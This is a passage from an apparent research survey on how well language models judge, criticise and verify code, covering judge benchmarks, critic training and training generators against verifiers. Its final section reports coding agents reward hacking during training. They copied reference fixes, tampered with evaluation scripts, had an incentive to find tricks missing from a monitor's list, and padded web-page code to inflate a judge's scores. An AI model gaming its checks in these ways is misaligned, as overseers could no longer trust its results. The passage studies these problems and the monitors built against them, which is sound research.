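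Errors by stronger generators were much harder to catch. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer is right by about 3.1 for the weak generator (1 ÷ 0.32) and by only 1.2 for the strong one (1 ÷ 0.83). In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, wrong answers from weak generators contained contradictions, while those from strong generators contained an early mistake, such as an overlooked case, followed by reasoning consistent with it.

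Judges accepted fewer right answers on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. One possible reason is that judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results. A judge's own solution is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, which leads the judge to reject right answers that disagree with it. A judge that works this way is a second generator, so it doesn't benefit from any way in which checking might be easier than solving.

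Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but this too depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved almost linearly with solving ability. On hard problems, stronger models were hardly better judges than weaker ones. Judging accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at about 65%, averaged over right and wrong answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

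Checking therefore helped fairly weak generators the most. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after OpenAI's GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. With a strong generator, replacing a small judge with GPT-4o made little difference, since both missed most of the errors. These models are now old, and today's judges would catch many of the errors they missed. But today's generators are stronger too, and results from any fixed pair of models can't show whether generation or checking has improved faster.

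### Trivia, Sudoku and the learning of facts

Song and colleagues also looked for tasks without a gap. On trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly, depending on size, but judging their own answers never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so asking it to check adds little.

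The Sudoku results were more surprising, because a computer program can easily check a finished puzzle by looking for repeated numbers. On four-by-four puzzles, the 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B Qwen-2 models gained nothing from judging their own solutions, while the 72B model went from 9% correct to 26%. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen, during training, many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku.

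Davidson and colleagues found a clear gap for facts, which seems to contradict the result on trivia. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them, and in most models the gap closed with further training. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they soon lost much of their ability to produce the invented ones, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

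The pattern also appeared in commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, for an average of 84%. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfection 100%, that is 68%, still above its 50% recall. The gap was smaller or absent for facts covered either very well or barely at all in the sources a model might learn from. More reasoning did not close the gap, as one would expect if the problem is a missing memory.

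The results most likely disagree because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied them, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model that wrongly remembers a score as 98–91 may easily reject 104–87 when someone else proposes it, but will probably accept 98–91. For the same reason, testing a model on bugs planted in sound programs may overstate how well it would review its own code.

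Davidson and colleagues also found a weakness specific to judging. After further training on a new version of an invented fact, the models switched from producing the old answer to producing the new one, but they accepted both as correct. Nothing in the new training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. Commercial models made a similar error when judging which song held a given position on a weekly music chart. They wrongly accepted the song from the week before or after more often than a random song from the top ten. A model could make the same mistake with a programming library whose functions have changed, writing code for the current version but also approving code for the old one.

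### Where judging is the weaker ability

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West and colleagues, hypothesized that generative models may not need a matching level of understanding to produce expert work. People usually need to understand a subject before they can do expert work in it. The paper's experiments with language and images supported this hypothesis about models overall, though the results varied between tasks.

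This is compatible with a positive discriminator-generator gap, because the hypothesis is about how models compare with people. A model might write better than most people, judge worse than they do, and still improve its output by choosing among its own drafts. But it does undermine the inference that a model that writes fluent code is also a competent reviewer, even though we would trust a person who wrote such code to know why it works.

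More recently, *TASTE* (2026) found judgement close to chance. Baig, Joren and Benton had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals, and asked ten AI safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the same researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident after discussion.

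Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst agreed 41% of the time. No model except Fable 5 did clearly better than chance, including Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reported a rerun on newer models, in which two others scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ±10 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

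On the scale that Saunders and colleagues used, a judge that performs at chance has a gap of zero. *TASTE* suggests that Opus 4.6 could not have improved its proposals by choosing among them, even though experienced researchers saw clear differences among them. It does not show that models are worse at judging proposals than at writing them, because nobody scored the generator's proposals against a standard.

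Some of the failures look avoidable. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted the probability that models gave to one of them by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Best-of-N selection always compares answers to the same question, so these 18 pairs are the most relevant to it. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

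The standard for a correct answer is less firm than in mathematics. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the benchmark covers the minority of cases where a clear preference emerged. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post doubted that the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

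### What separates the tasks

Complexity theory would predict a large gap for Sudoku and logical formulas, a smaller one for mathematical word problems and none for trivia. The prediction holds when models judge their own answers to trivia questions, but several models gained from judging their answers to word problems and not from judging their Sudoku solutions. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in theory, but a model benefits from this only if it can carry out the check.

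For checking to help, its errors must also differ from those made in generating the answer. Checking the rows of a completed Sudoku does not repeat the guesses used to fill them in. But a model that checks a mathematics answer by solving the problem again may well repeat its original mistake, and a model that misremembers a fact can check it only against the same memory. Research proposals have no agreed checking procedure, so the model has to predict what experienced people would think of them.

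Code contains problems of all these kinds. A model can find the main flaw in the "/safedir" function by tracing the path "/safedir_old/secret" through the code line by line, which is like checking a Sudoku. Finding the other flaw requires knowledge of how `abspath` treats symbolic links, which is more like answering a trivia question. If the instructions had not specified whether links out of the directory were allowed, the model would have to guess what the user wanted, and reading the code more carefully would not help.

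## How well models judge code by reading it

To test a model as a discriminator for code, researchers ask it to judge programs that they already know to be right or wrong. The model sees the task and the text of the program, but cannot run anything. Current models are very good at this when the program is a short function. They are much less reliable on changes to large programs, where a change's correctness may depend on code in a different file.

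### The standard test

Many studies use a design that appeared early on in *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024). Gu, Li and colleagues had open models write many programs for each problem, used reference tests to separate the right programs from the wrong ones, and kept five of each. A model that accepted every program or guessed would therefore score 50%. Balancing each problem separately also prevents a model from scoring better by recognising hard problems, the shortcut that worried Saunders and colleagues.

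Gu and colleagues discarded the most obvious failures. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, they kept a wrong program only if it passed at least 10% of the tests. They called the remaining wrong programs "counterfeits". CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% of programs correctly, and were much more likely to accept a wrong program than to reject a correct one. GPT-4 judged about 80% correctly and was not biased towards accepting programs. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results from a larger test of models of that generation. Eight models judged about 2,700 Java and Python functions, and even the best of them, GPT-4-turbo, often made mistakes.

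Other researchers show the judge two programs, one right and one wrong, and ask which is right. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 such pairs, built from programming-competition problems. Some pairs contain two solutions to a problem, some contain two repairs of a faulty solution, and some contain two test cases, one with a wrong expected output. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. This is easier than judging one program alone, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two is wrong. When ten models instead scored each solution separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied.

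### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Much of the improvement came with models that reason at length before they answer. Of the 26 judges that Jiang and colleagues tested, those without such reasoning averaged below 60%, including 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically to judge. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 66%, and the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82%.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 1,036 short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of those labelled correct. These rates would give an accuracy of about 94% on a balanced set.

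| Study | Code to judge | Judge | Accuracy when half is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2024 | short functions, with errors made by models | three models, including GPT-3.5 | about 60% |
| Gu and colleagues, 2024 | the same | GPT-4 | about 80% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2025 | pairs from competition problems, with errors made by models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% |
| Farrag, 2026 | short functions, with planted bugs | average of six models | 94%, or 98% with corrected labels |

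The rows use different programs, so comparing them exaggerates or understates the progress by an unknown amount. Farrag's results can be compared more fairly with those of Jin and Chen, whose study Farrag was repeating and who had tested five earlier models. On the same programs with the same scoring, the average false-alarm rate fell from 42% in Jin and Chen's study to 15% in Farrag's, and the false-acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 6.8%.

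The weaker judges of 2024 too often accepted buggy code, while current models mostly err by rejecting correct code. How often they do this varies widely. GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the programs labelled correct, and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Farrag cites a similar result for Verilog, a hardware design language. Twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

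Many of these false alarms came from errors in the benchmark. The published tests for MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, defined their checks but never ran them, so all 533 programs labelled correct passed, along with 252 buggy ones. Farrag relabelled the programs using stronger tests, but 79 that still counted as correct failed on some valid input, such as a very large or negative number. One round of checks confirmed 39 of these faults, and in 29 of those cases a model that rejected the program had already named the defect. With the labels corrected, the false-alarm rate fell from 10.6% to 3.7%. The true rate may be slightly higher, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

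The same experiment suggests that the discriminator-critic gap is now very small for short functions. When the models also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8% of buggy programs. Other models graded the explanations and judged that they identified the planted bug in 99.5% of correct rejections, and 93% of the fixes passed the tests. Requiring explanations and fixes raised the false-alarm rate from 3.7% to 5.9%. In 2024, by contrast, Gu and colleagues found that when a model was told only that its program was wrong, it was usually less likely to repair the program than to write a correct one by starting again.

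These programs are close to the easiest case, though. Someone planted the bugs in well-known solutions, and spotting them may take little more than remembering the original code. HumanEval and MBPP both date from 2021, so current models have probably seen many solutions to them during training. CodeJudgeBench uses errors that strong models made on newer and harder problems, which are closer to what a reviewer of generated code would face.

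### Wrong programs that look right

One task in *The Counterfeit Conundrum* was to check that every opening bracket in a string has a corresponding closing bracket. A counterfeit solution worked, in simplified form, like this:

```python
def correct_bracketing(s):
    return s.count("<") == s.count(">")
```

This function wrongly accepts "><", where the closing bracket comes first. GPT-3.5 judged it correct, reasoning that equal numbers of opening and closing brackets mean every bracket has a partner. When GPT-3.5 wrote the function itself, it correctly required the closing bracket to come after the opening one, so the discriminator-generator gap was negative on this problem.

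Gu and colleagues investigated such mistakes by giving models a program and an input, without the task, and asking what the program would output. On inputs where a counterfeit goes wrong, every model except GPT-4 often predicted what a correct program would output, sometimes more often than it predicted the real output. GPT-4 made this mistake less often. Because the models had not seen the task, they must have inferred the program's purpose from its text and then assumed that the program achieved it. A reader could make the same mistake with the "/safedir" function, because `startswith("/safedir")` makes the programmer's intention so clear that the reader may not consider what else begins with those characters.

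How often a model solved a problem had almost no relation to how well it judged other programs for that problem.

### Order, comments and style

A judge's verdict can depend on which of two programs comes first. Swapping the order changed the accuracy of judges in CodeJudgeBench by up to 14 percentage points, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly stable. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), which compared judges' verdicts with developers' preferences rather than test results, also found that much of the judges' error seemed to come from order. Reward models avoid this problem because they score each answer separately, but they agreed with developers less often overall. When a judge compares pairs, the usual remedy is to ask again with the order reversed and distrust any verdict that changes.

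Comments have a smaller effect. When Jiang and colleagues removed all comments from the solutions, the average accuracy of 12 judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. When they included everything the generator had written around its code, accuracy rose to 71.4%. They recommend giving the judge the full answer, which seems reasonable for honest answers, because an explanation shows what the code is meant to do and the judge can compare this with the task. But a generator trained on the judge's scores, unlike the ones in this study, has an incentive to persuade the judge, and it can easily add confident comments to incorrect code.

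### Favour towards a model's own code

A model may prefer its own code because that code is better. One way to separate bias from good judgement is to have a third model judge the same pairs. *Style, Not Self* (2026) describes such a test on MBPP, in which the judges did not know which model had written each solution. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's solution 63% and 64% of the time, so Claude's apparent bias towards its own code was 11 or 12 percentage points.

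Most of this self-preference seems to be a preference for documentation. When only one of two solutions had a docstring (a short description at the top of a function), Claude picked that one 84% of the time. DeepSeek writes terse code, and it preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. After the researchers normalised the style of all solutions, no significant self-preference remained. The bias still matters when a model reviews its own code, because that code has the style the model prefers, but a formatting tool could remove much of it.

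A different bias appears when the model is told who wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own patches (proposed code changes) as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. Developers can easily avoid this by asking for the review in a new conversation that does not mention the author.

When models judge one program at a time, self-preference may not appear. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) had four older open models, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, write C programs for 100 tasks. Each model then judged its own programs and those of the other three. Between 46% and 65% of the programs passed the tests, and the models were very poor at identifying which ones. They found no self-preference, but this result is limited because some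 models gave nearly the same verdict on every program, and a model that approves all code cannot favour its own.

### Errors that models share

Using a different model as the reviewer may not solve the problem. Gu and colleagues found no evidence that models are especially bad at spotting their own mistakes. A model's counterfeits confused other models as much as they confused the model that wrote them.

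CodeJudgeBench supports the same conclusion. All 12 judges in one comparison were more accurate on solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (79% on average) than on solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro (62%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were themselves both more accurate on Claude's solutions, so Gemini's lower score on its own pairs (73%, against 90% on Claude's) is weak evidence that it is blind to its own errors. Part of the difference may come from the problems, because a problem was included only if the generator had produced both correct and incorrect solutions to it, and for a stronger generator those are harder problems.

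In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested best-of-N selection by sampling five solutions to each problem and counting a success only if the judge preferred a correct solution to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions but only 42% of the time with its own.

The strongest evidence that judges share errors comes from a test on pairs sorted by difficulty. Jiang and colleagues used only the best judges to sort them, and called a pair hard if few of those judges got it right. Prometheus-14B, a much weaker judge, scored 76% on the easy code-generation pairs and 43% on the hard ones. If the hard pairs were just difficult to tell apart, a weak judge would fall to 50%, the score expected from guessing. A score of 43% suggests that something about the wrong programs misleads weak and strong judges alike. If so, a second model catches fewer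 of the first one's errors than its own accuracy would suggest.

Asking the same model again helps even less. In a sample of 167 cases where a model rejected a program labelled correct, Farrag found that a second attempt with the same model reversed only 28 of the rejections.

### Judging changes to a whole repository

A short function contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge it. A patch to a large program may depend on code in dozens of other files, and running the tests requires a working copy of the program with the right versions of all its libraries. Developers usually package this environment with a tool called Docker, and building one for every project is expensive. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model to judge patches without it. Dockerless receives a bug report, a patch to judge and a reference patch that is known to work,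 and then does the following:

1. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break.
2. For each question, a separate copy of the model searches the project's files, without changing or running anything, and returns an answer with the relevant lines of code.
3. The model reads the answers and both patches, and gives the probability that the patch fixes the bug.

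In one case, a patch to the plotting library matplotlib fixed the colour of a label with a conditional expression, whereas the reference patch introduced a new variable. The patch passed the tests. An earlier judge that did not search the files scored it 0.035 out of 1. Dockerless scored it 0.996 after finding that the fix applied to both the horizontal and vertical axes.

Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. If two correct patches score 0.9 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct patch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. For a judge that answers only yes or no, the AUC equals its accuracy on a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches.

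| Judge | AUC on SWE-bench Verified | AUC on Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE Verifier, the strongest earlier open verifier | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| Dockerless | 81.0 | 72.1 |

Both sets consist of patches that coding agents wrote for bugs in real projects, half of them right and half wrong. Searching the files explains little of Dockerless's 14.3-point lead over the strongest open verifier. Dockerless scored 78.3 on SWE-bench Verified without asking any questions, so searching added only 2.7 points, and asking six or eight questions worked slightly less well than asking four. Most of the lead must come from the training and the reference patch. GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 also saw the reference patch, but they answered only yes or no. This puts them at some disadvantage on this measure, because a model that accepted two patches could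 not rank one above the other.

The reference patch also limits where Dockerless is useful, because someone reviewing a new change has no correct version to compare it with. Zeng and colleagues intend it for training coding agents on bugs that have already been fixed, where a correct version exists. An agent trained on Dockerless's scores fixed 62.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for one trained on real test results.

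GPT-5.4's results may be more relevant to ordinary review. When shown a working solution, it correctly judged only about 76% of these patches, and about 60% of the other set. Newer models would probably do better, but these figures are well below the 94–98% on short functions.

A model that can run code doesn't necessarily run the code it is reviewing. Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs with permission to run code. It caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran a program as submitted only once. Running the fix can show that the fix works, but it doesn't provide evidence that the original program was wrong.

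### From a balanced test to real use

In practice, wrong programs rarely make up half of the total. Their share may be far lower for routine changes and far higher for hard tasks. A checker's precision changes with that share, even if its two error rates stay the same. The table compares GPT-4 in 2024 with the models that Farrag tested. It treats GPT-4's 80% accuracy as a 20% rate for both errors, and uses the other models' corrected rates of 3.7% for false alarms and 1.0% for false acceptances.

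| Wrong programs in 1,000 | Justified complaints, GPT-4 | Justified complaints, 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 495 of 514 (96%) |
| 100 | 80 of 260 (31%) | 99 of 132 (75%) |
| 10 | 8 of 206 (4%) | 10 of 47 (21%) |

If 10 programs in 1,000 are wrong, nearly four out of five complaints from an excellent checker are false alarms. Accuracy does not show this. If 100 programs in 1,000 are wrong, a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate, and GPT-4 is still 80% accurate. Yet GPT-4 would be more useful, because only 2.7% of the code it accepted would be wrong, instead of 10%.

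On hard tasks, the danger is that the model accepts wrong code. If 700 of 1,000 programs were wrong, 37% of the code that GPT-4 accepted would be wrong, compared with about 2% for the 2026 models.

AUC does not change with the share of wrong code, which makes it convenient for comparing judges, but it does not show how many errors of each kind a judge makes at a given acceptance threshold. When AUC is calculated across many tasks, a judge can also raise its AUC by recognising which tasks are hard.

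The error rates will also differ in practice. Every buggy program behind the 1.0% figure had failed its reference tests. In a project that runs tests before review, most such programs would never reach the reviewer, and the remaining bugs would be those the tests had missed.

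## Training models to criticise code, and training generators against them

Most of the judges described so far were not specially trained to find faults. Developers can train a model to do this, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This should widen the gap between judging and writing. Developers can also use a trained checker's scores as the reward for a generator, but this can undo the gain because it encourages reward hacking.

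### Planting bugs to train a critic

To reward good critiques, someone has to know which critiques are good. People who compare critiques of ordinary model-written code often disagree, since they may not know what is wrong with the code either. When McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT in 2024, they had paid contractors plant bugs first, so that most comparisons involved at least one known flaw. The training had four steps:

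1. A contractor takes an answer that ChatGPT gave to a programming request, edits a subtle bug into it, and describes the bug as a reviewer would. An existing critic should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rate whether each critique finds the planted bug, overlooks other serious problems, quibbles, or invents problems, and then rank the critiques overall.
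3. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

In one example, a function had to return n separate empty lists, and the original code built them with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changed this to `[[]] * n`, which looks tidier and prints the same result. But it repeats the same list n times, so adding an item to one adds it to all. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because the contractors' rankings were less consistent when they had no known bug to look for.

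A search then improves the finished critic's output. CriticGPT writes each critique as a series of quotes from the code, with a comment on each. The search repeatedly makes it start another quote, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. From the 28 critiques that result, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of quoted passages.

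A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more invented ones. Users can change k without retraining the model.

The contractors compared with CriticGPT reported a median of five years' Python experience. They spent a median of 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT, which had not been trained as a critic. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did badly mainly because they wrote short reviews, and partly because they did not know some of the libraries. The researchers also estimated that a model without the critic training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

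CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs, so it performs best on them. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Even this set leaves out the subtlest errors, because it contains only bugs that a person had already noticed. Reinforcement learning also trained the critic to ignore kinds of error that contractors rarely planted, although the search partly offset this.

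CriticGPT invented problems much more often than the contractors did, though less often than ChatGPT. It correctly criticised the `startswith` test in the "/safedir" function, but it also complained that opening the file in read mode ignored a possible need to write to it and might create vulnerabilities. Contractors who received CriticGPT's critique as a draft often deleted such comments and seldom added their own. Raters preferred these joint critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, which is no better than CriticGPT's result alone. But the teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did at any setting of k where it covered real problems equally well.

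McAleese and colleagues also trained discriminators to predict whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the best discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time. A critic can therefore find flaws that a discriminator from the same family of models misses. The researchers concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to bring out all of a model's knowledge.

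In one experiment, critiques did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run any code. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find wrong solutions that were hard to recognise, but they gave each solution only one critique. As with best-of-N selection, heavy sampling turned up errors that a checker using far less computation could not detect.

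### Rewarding critiques that lead to a fix

Human ratings are expensive, and a critique can look helpful without being useful. When the code has tests, a critique can be measured more directly by giving it to a generator, having the generator revise its program, and running the tests on the revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure as the reward for training a critic called CTRL. The generator was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the critic was trained from the same model. Once trained, the critic needs only the problem and the program, not test results.

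Two rates determine how much such a critic helps. Let r be the share of right programs that remain right after a revision, and f the share of wrong programs that the revision fixes. If a share p of programs is right before a round of revision, the share afterwards is

p × r + (1 − p) × f.

If the rates stay the same from round to round, the share of correct programs settles at f ÷ (1 − r + f). In a simulation, Xie and colleagues started with 10% of programs correct. With r = 0.7 and f = 0.15, the calculated share is 20.5% after one round and 33% in the long run. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.3, it is 36% and 75%. A critic that keeps faulting correct code therefore limits the share of correct programs, however many rounds of revision there are.

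Their results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, show both rates at work. All figures are percentages of all programs.

| Critic | Fixed in one round | Spoiled in one round | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder without critic training | 2.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 2.1 | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| CTRL after its first stage of training | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.4 | – |
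| CTRL | 4.7 | 0.9 | 11.8 | 16.2 |

The untrained critic's feedback broke nearly a quarter of the programs that were correct at first (1.8 of 7.9 percentage points). In one round, CTRL's critiques fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o's but broke fewer than half as many.

In the first stage of training, the critic learned to imitate critiques written by a model that had been given the test results. This raised the F1 score of its verdicts (a combination of precision and recall) from 61% to 69%, but the revisions were no better than with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning then made the critiques much more useful, while the F1 score stayed at 69%. The critic thus improved at recognising bad code and at explaining how to fix it in different stages, so better discrimination does not by itself close the discriminator-critic gap.

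CTRL also helped a stronger generator. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the CodeContests problems unaided and 25.5% after five rounds of CTRL's critiques, while five rounds of its own critiques left it at 20.6%. But the benefit did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer competition problems, GPT-4o reached 34.1% with CTRL's critiques and 35.5% with those of the untrained Qwen model. With Qwen as the generator, CTRL's gains on LiveCodeBench and on simple Python tasks were about one to three percentage points. The revised programs were also slower, and 16.6% of them ran out of time on LiveCodeBench, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

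Where there are no tests, another model can judge the revision. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a generator revise each answer five times after reading a critique, and rewarded the critic according to how often a judge preferred the revision to the original. On code, one of the five kinds of task they used, GPT-4 preferred the revision about 60% of the time when a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote the critique without critic training. Training the critic on the judge's preferences between critiques raised this to 62%, while training it on preferences between revisions instead raised it to 73%. The comparison supports rewarding critiques for the revisions they lead to rather than for how good they look. A judge's preference is weaker evidence than a test, since a revision may only look better, but Yu and colleagues also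 found gains on Python problems with tests.

### What makes the training work

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested which parts of reinforcement learning matter for training a good discriminator. Each model read two to five solutions to a competition problem, only one of them fully correct, and earned a reward for picking that one. They compared the full method with three versions, each missing one part. One version learned only from its correct picks. Another learned from answers collected in advance instead of new ones from the current model. A third reasoned only briefly before answering. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets, on which guessing would score about 32%.

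| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44% | 65% | 81% |
| Learning only from correct picks | 32% | 53% | 67% |
| Answers collected in advance | 21% | 56% | 74% |
| Brief reasoning | 35% | 50% | 54% |

Fresh attempts mattered most for the smallest model, which almost never gave a right answer before training, so there was little good material to collect in advance. Long reasoning mattered most for the largest model. But the table overstates the benefit of the reasoning style, because the full method also had four times as much room to reason. With equal room, the full method scored 38%, 51% and 63%. Learning from mistakes added 12 or 13 points at every size.

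The wrong programs in the training data came from weak generators and failed at least half of their tests, so their errors were fairly obvious. Venkatkrishna and colleagues could therefore test how well the skill transfers. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 88% on new problems of the same kind and 84% on programs written by stronger generators, but only 67% when the wrong programs passed 70–90% of their tests. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 4.85% with stronger generators and by 14.2% when the wrong programs passed most of their tests.

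This may be compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong generators' errors are much harder to catch, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues required the wrong programs from weak and strong generators to fail a similar share of tests. Both results would follow if strong generators' wrong programs are more often almost right, and such programs are harder for verifiers to catch. A developer who wants a verifier for a strong generator's code should therefore include almost-right programs in the verifier's training data, even if a weak model wrote them.

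Training can thus widen the gap considerably, most reliably for errors that resemble the training examples. But none of these experiments rewarded the generator for misleading the critic.

### When the generator trains on the verdicts

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team gives three requirements for a good training signal. It must be scalable, meaning cheap enough to produce in large quantities. It must be faithful, reflecting what the user actually wants. And it must be robust, remaining faithful when a generator is trying to score highly. In the team's view, existing checkers usually meet two of the three:

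| Checker | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | yes | covers only part of what the user wants | fairly |
| Language model as judge | yes | yes | no |
| Human expert | no | yes | yes |

A test suite checks only the final code, so it cannot distinguish a fix that the agent worked out from one that it copied. The Qwen Team trained agents to fix bugs from real projects, after removing later versions of the code from the project history and cutting off internet access where the task did not need it. About 60% of all attempts passed the tests. Agents found a copy of the solution in 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed. They tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8% of attempts, but only 41% of those passed, perhaps because agents tamper when they are stuck.

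To discourage this, the team added a monitor that examines every command, file access and network request. When an attempt matches a known trick, such as opening the original fix on GitHub, the monitor reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, another model looks through recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks of real bugs, with totals added.

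| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no flagged behaviour ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with flagged behaviour ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The agent trained without the monitor passed the tests more often, so someone who looked only at test results would have chosen it. During its training, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of clean solutions fell sharply.

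These figures depend on the monitor's definition of clean. The same monitor measured the hacking and supplied the penalty, so the agent had an incentive to find tricks missing from the monitor's list. Any such trick would count as clean, so the true rate of hacking may be above 0.56%. An agent that looked up the original fix might also have managed without it, so some of the 28.57% may be bugs it could have fixed honestly.

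Generators can fool language models that act as judges with cruder tricks. The Qwen Team trained a generator to write web pages, rewarding it with scores from a judge that was given the code and screenshots. The generator wrote longer and longer code, which the judge scored more highly. When the judge was instead given recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, the code's length remained stable. The generator trained this way also scored better on new tasks.

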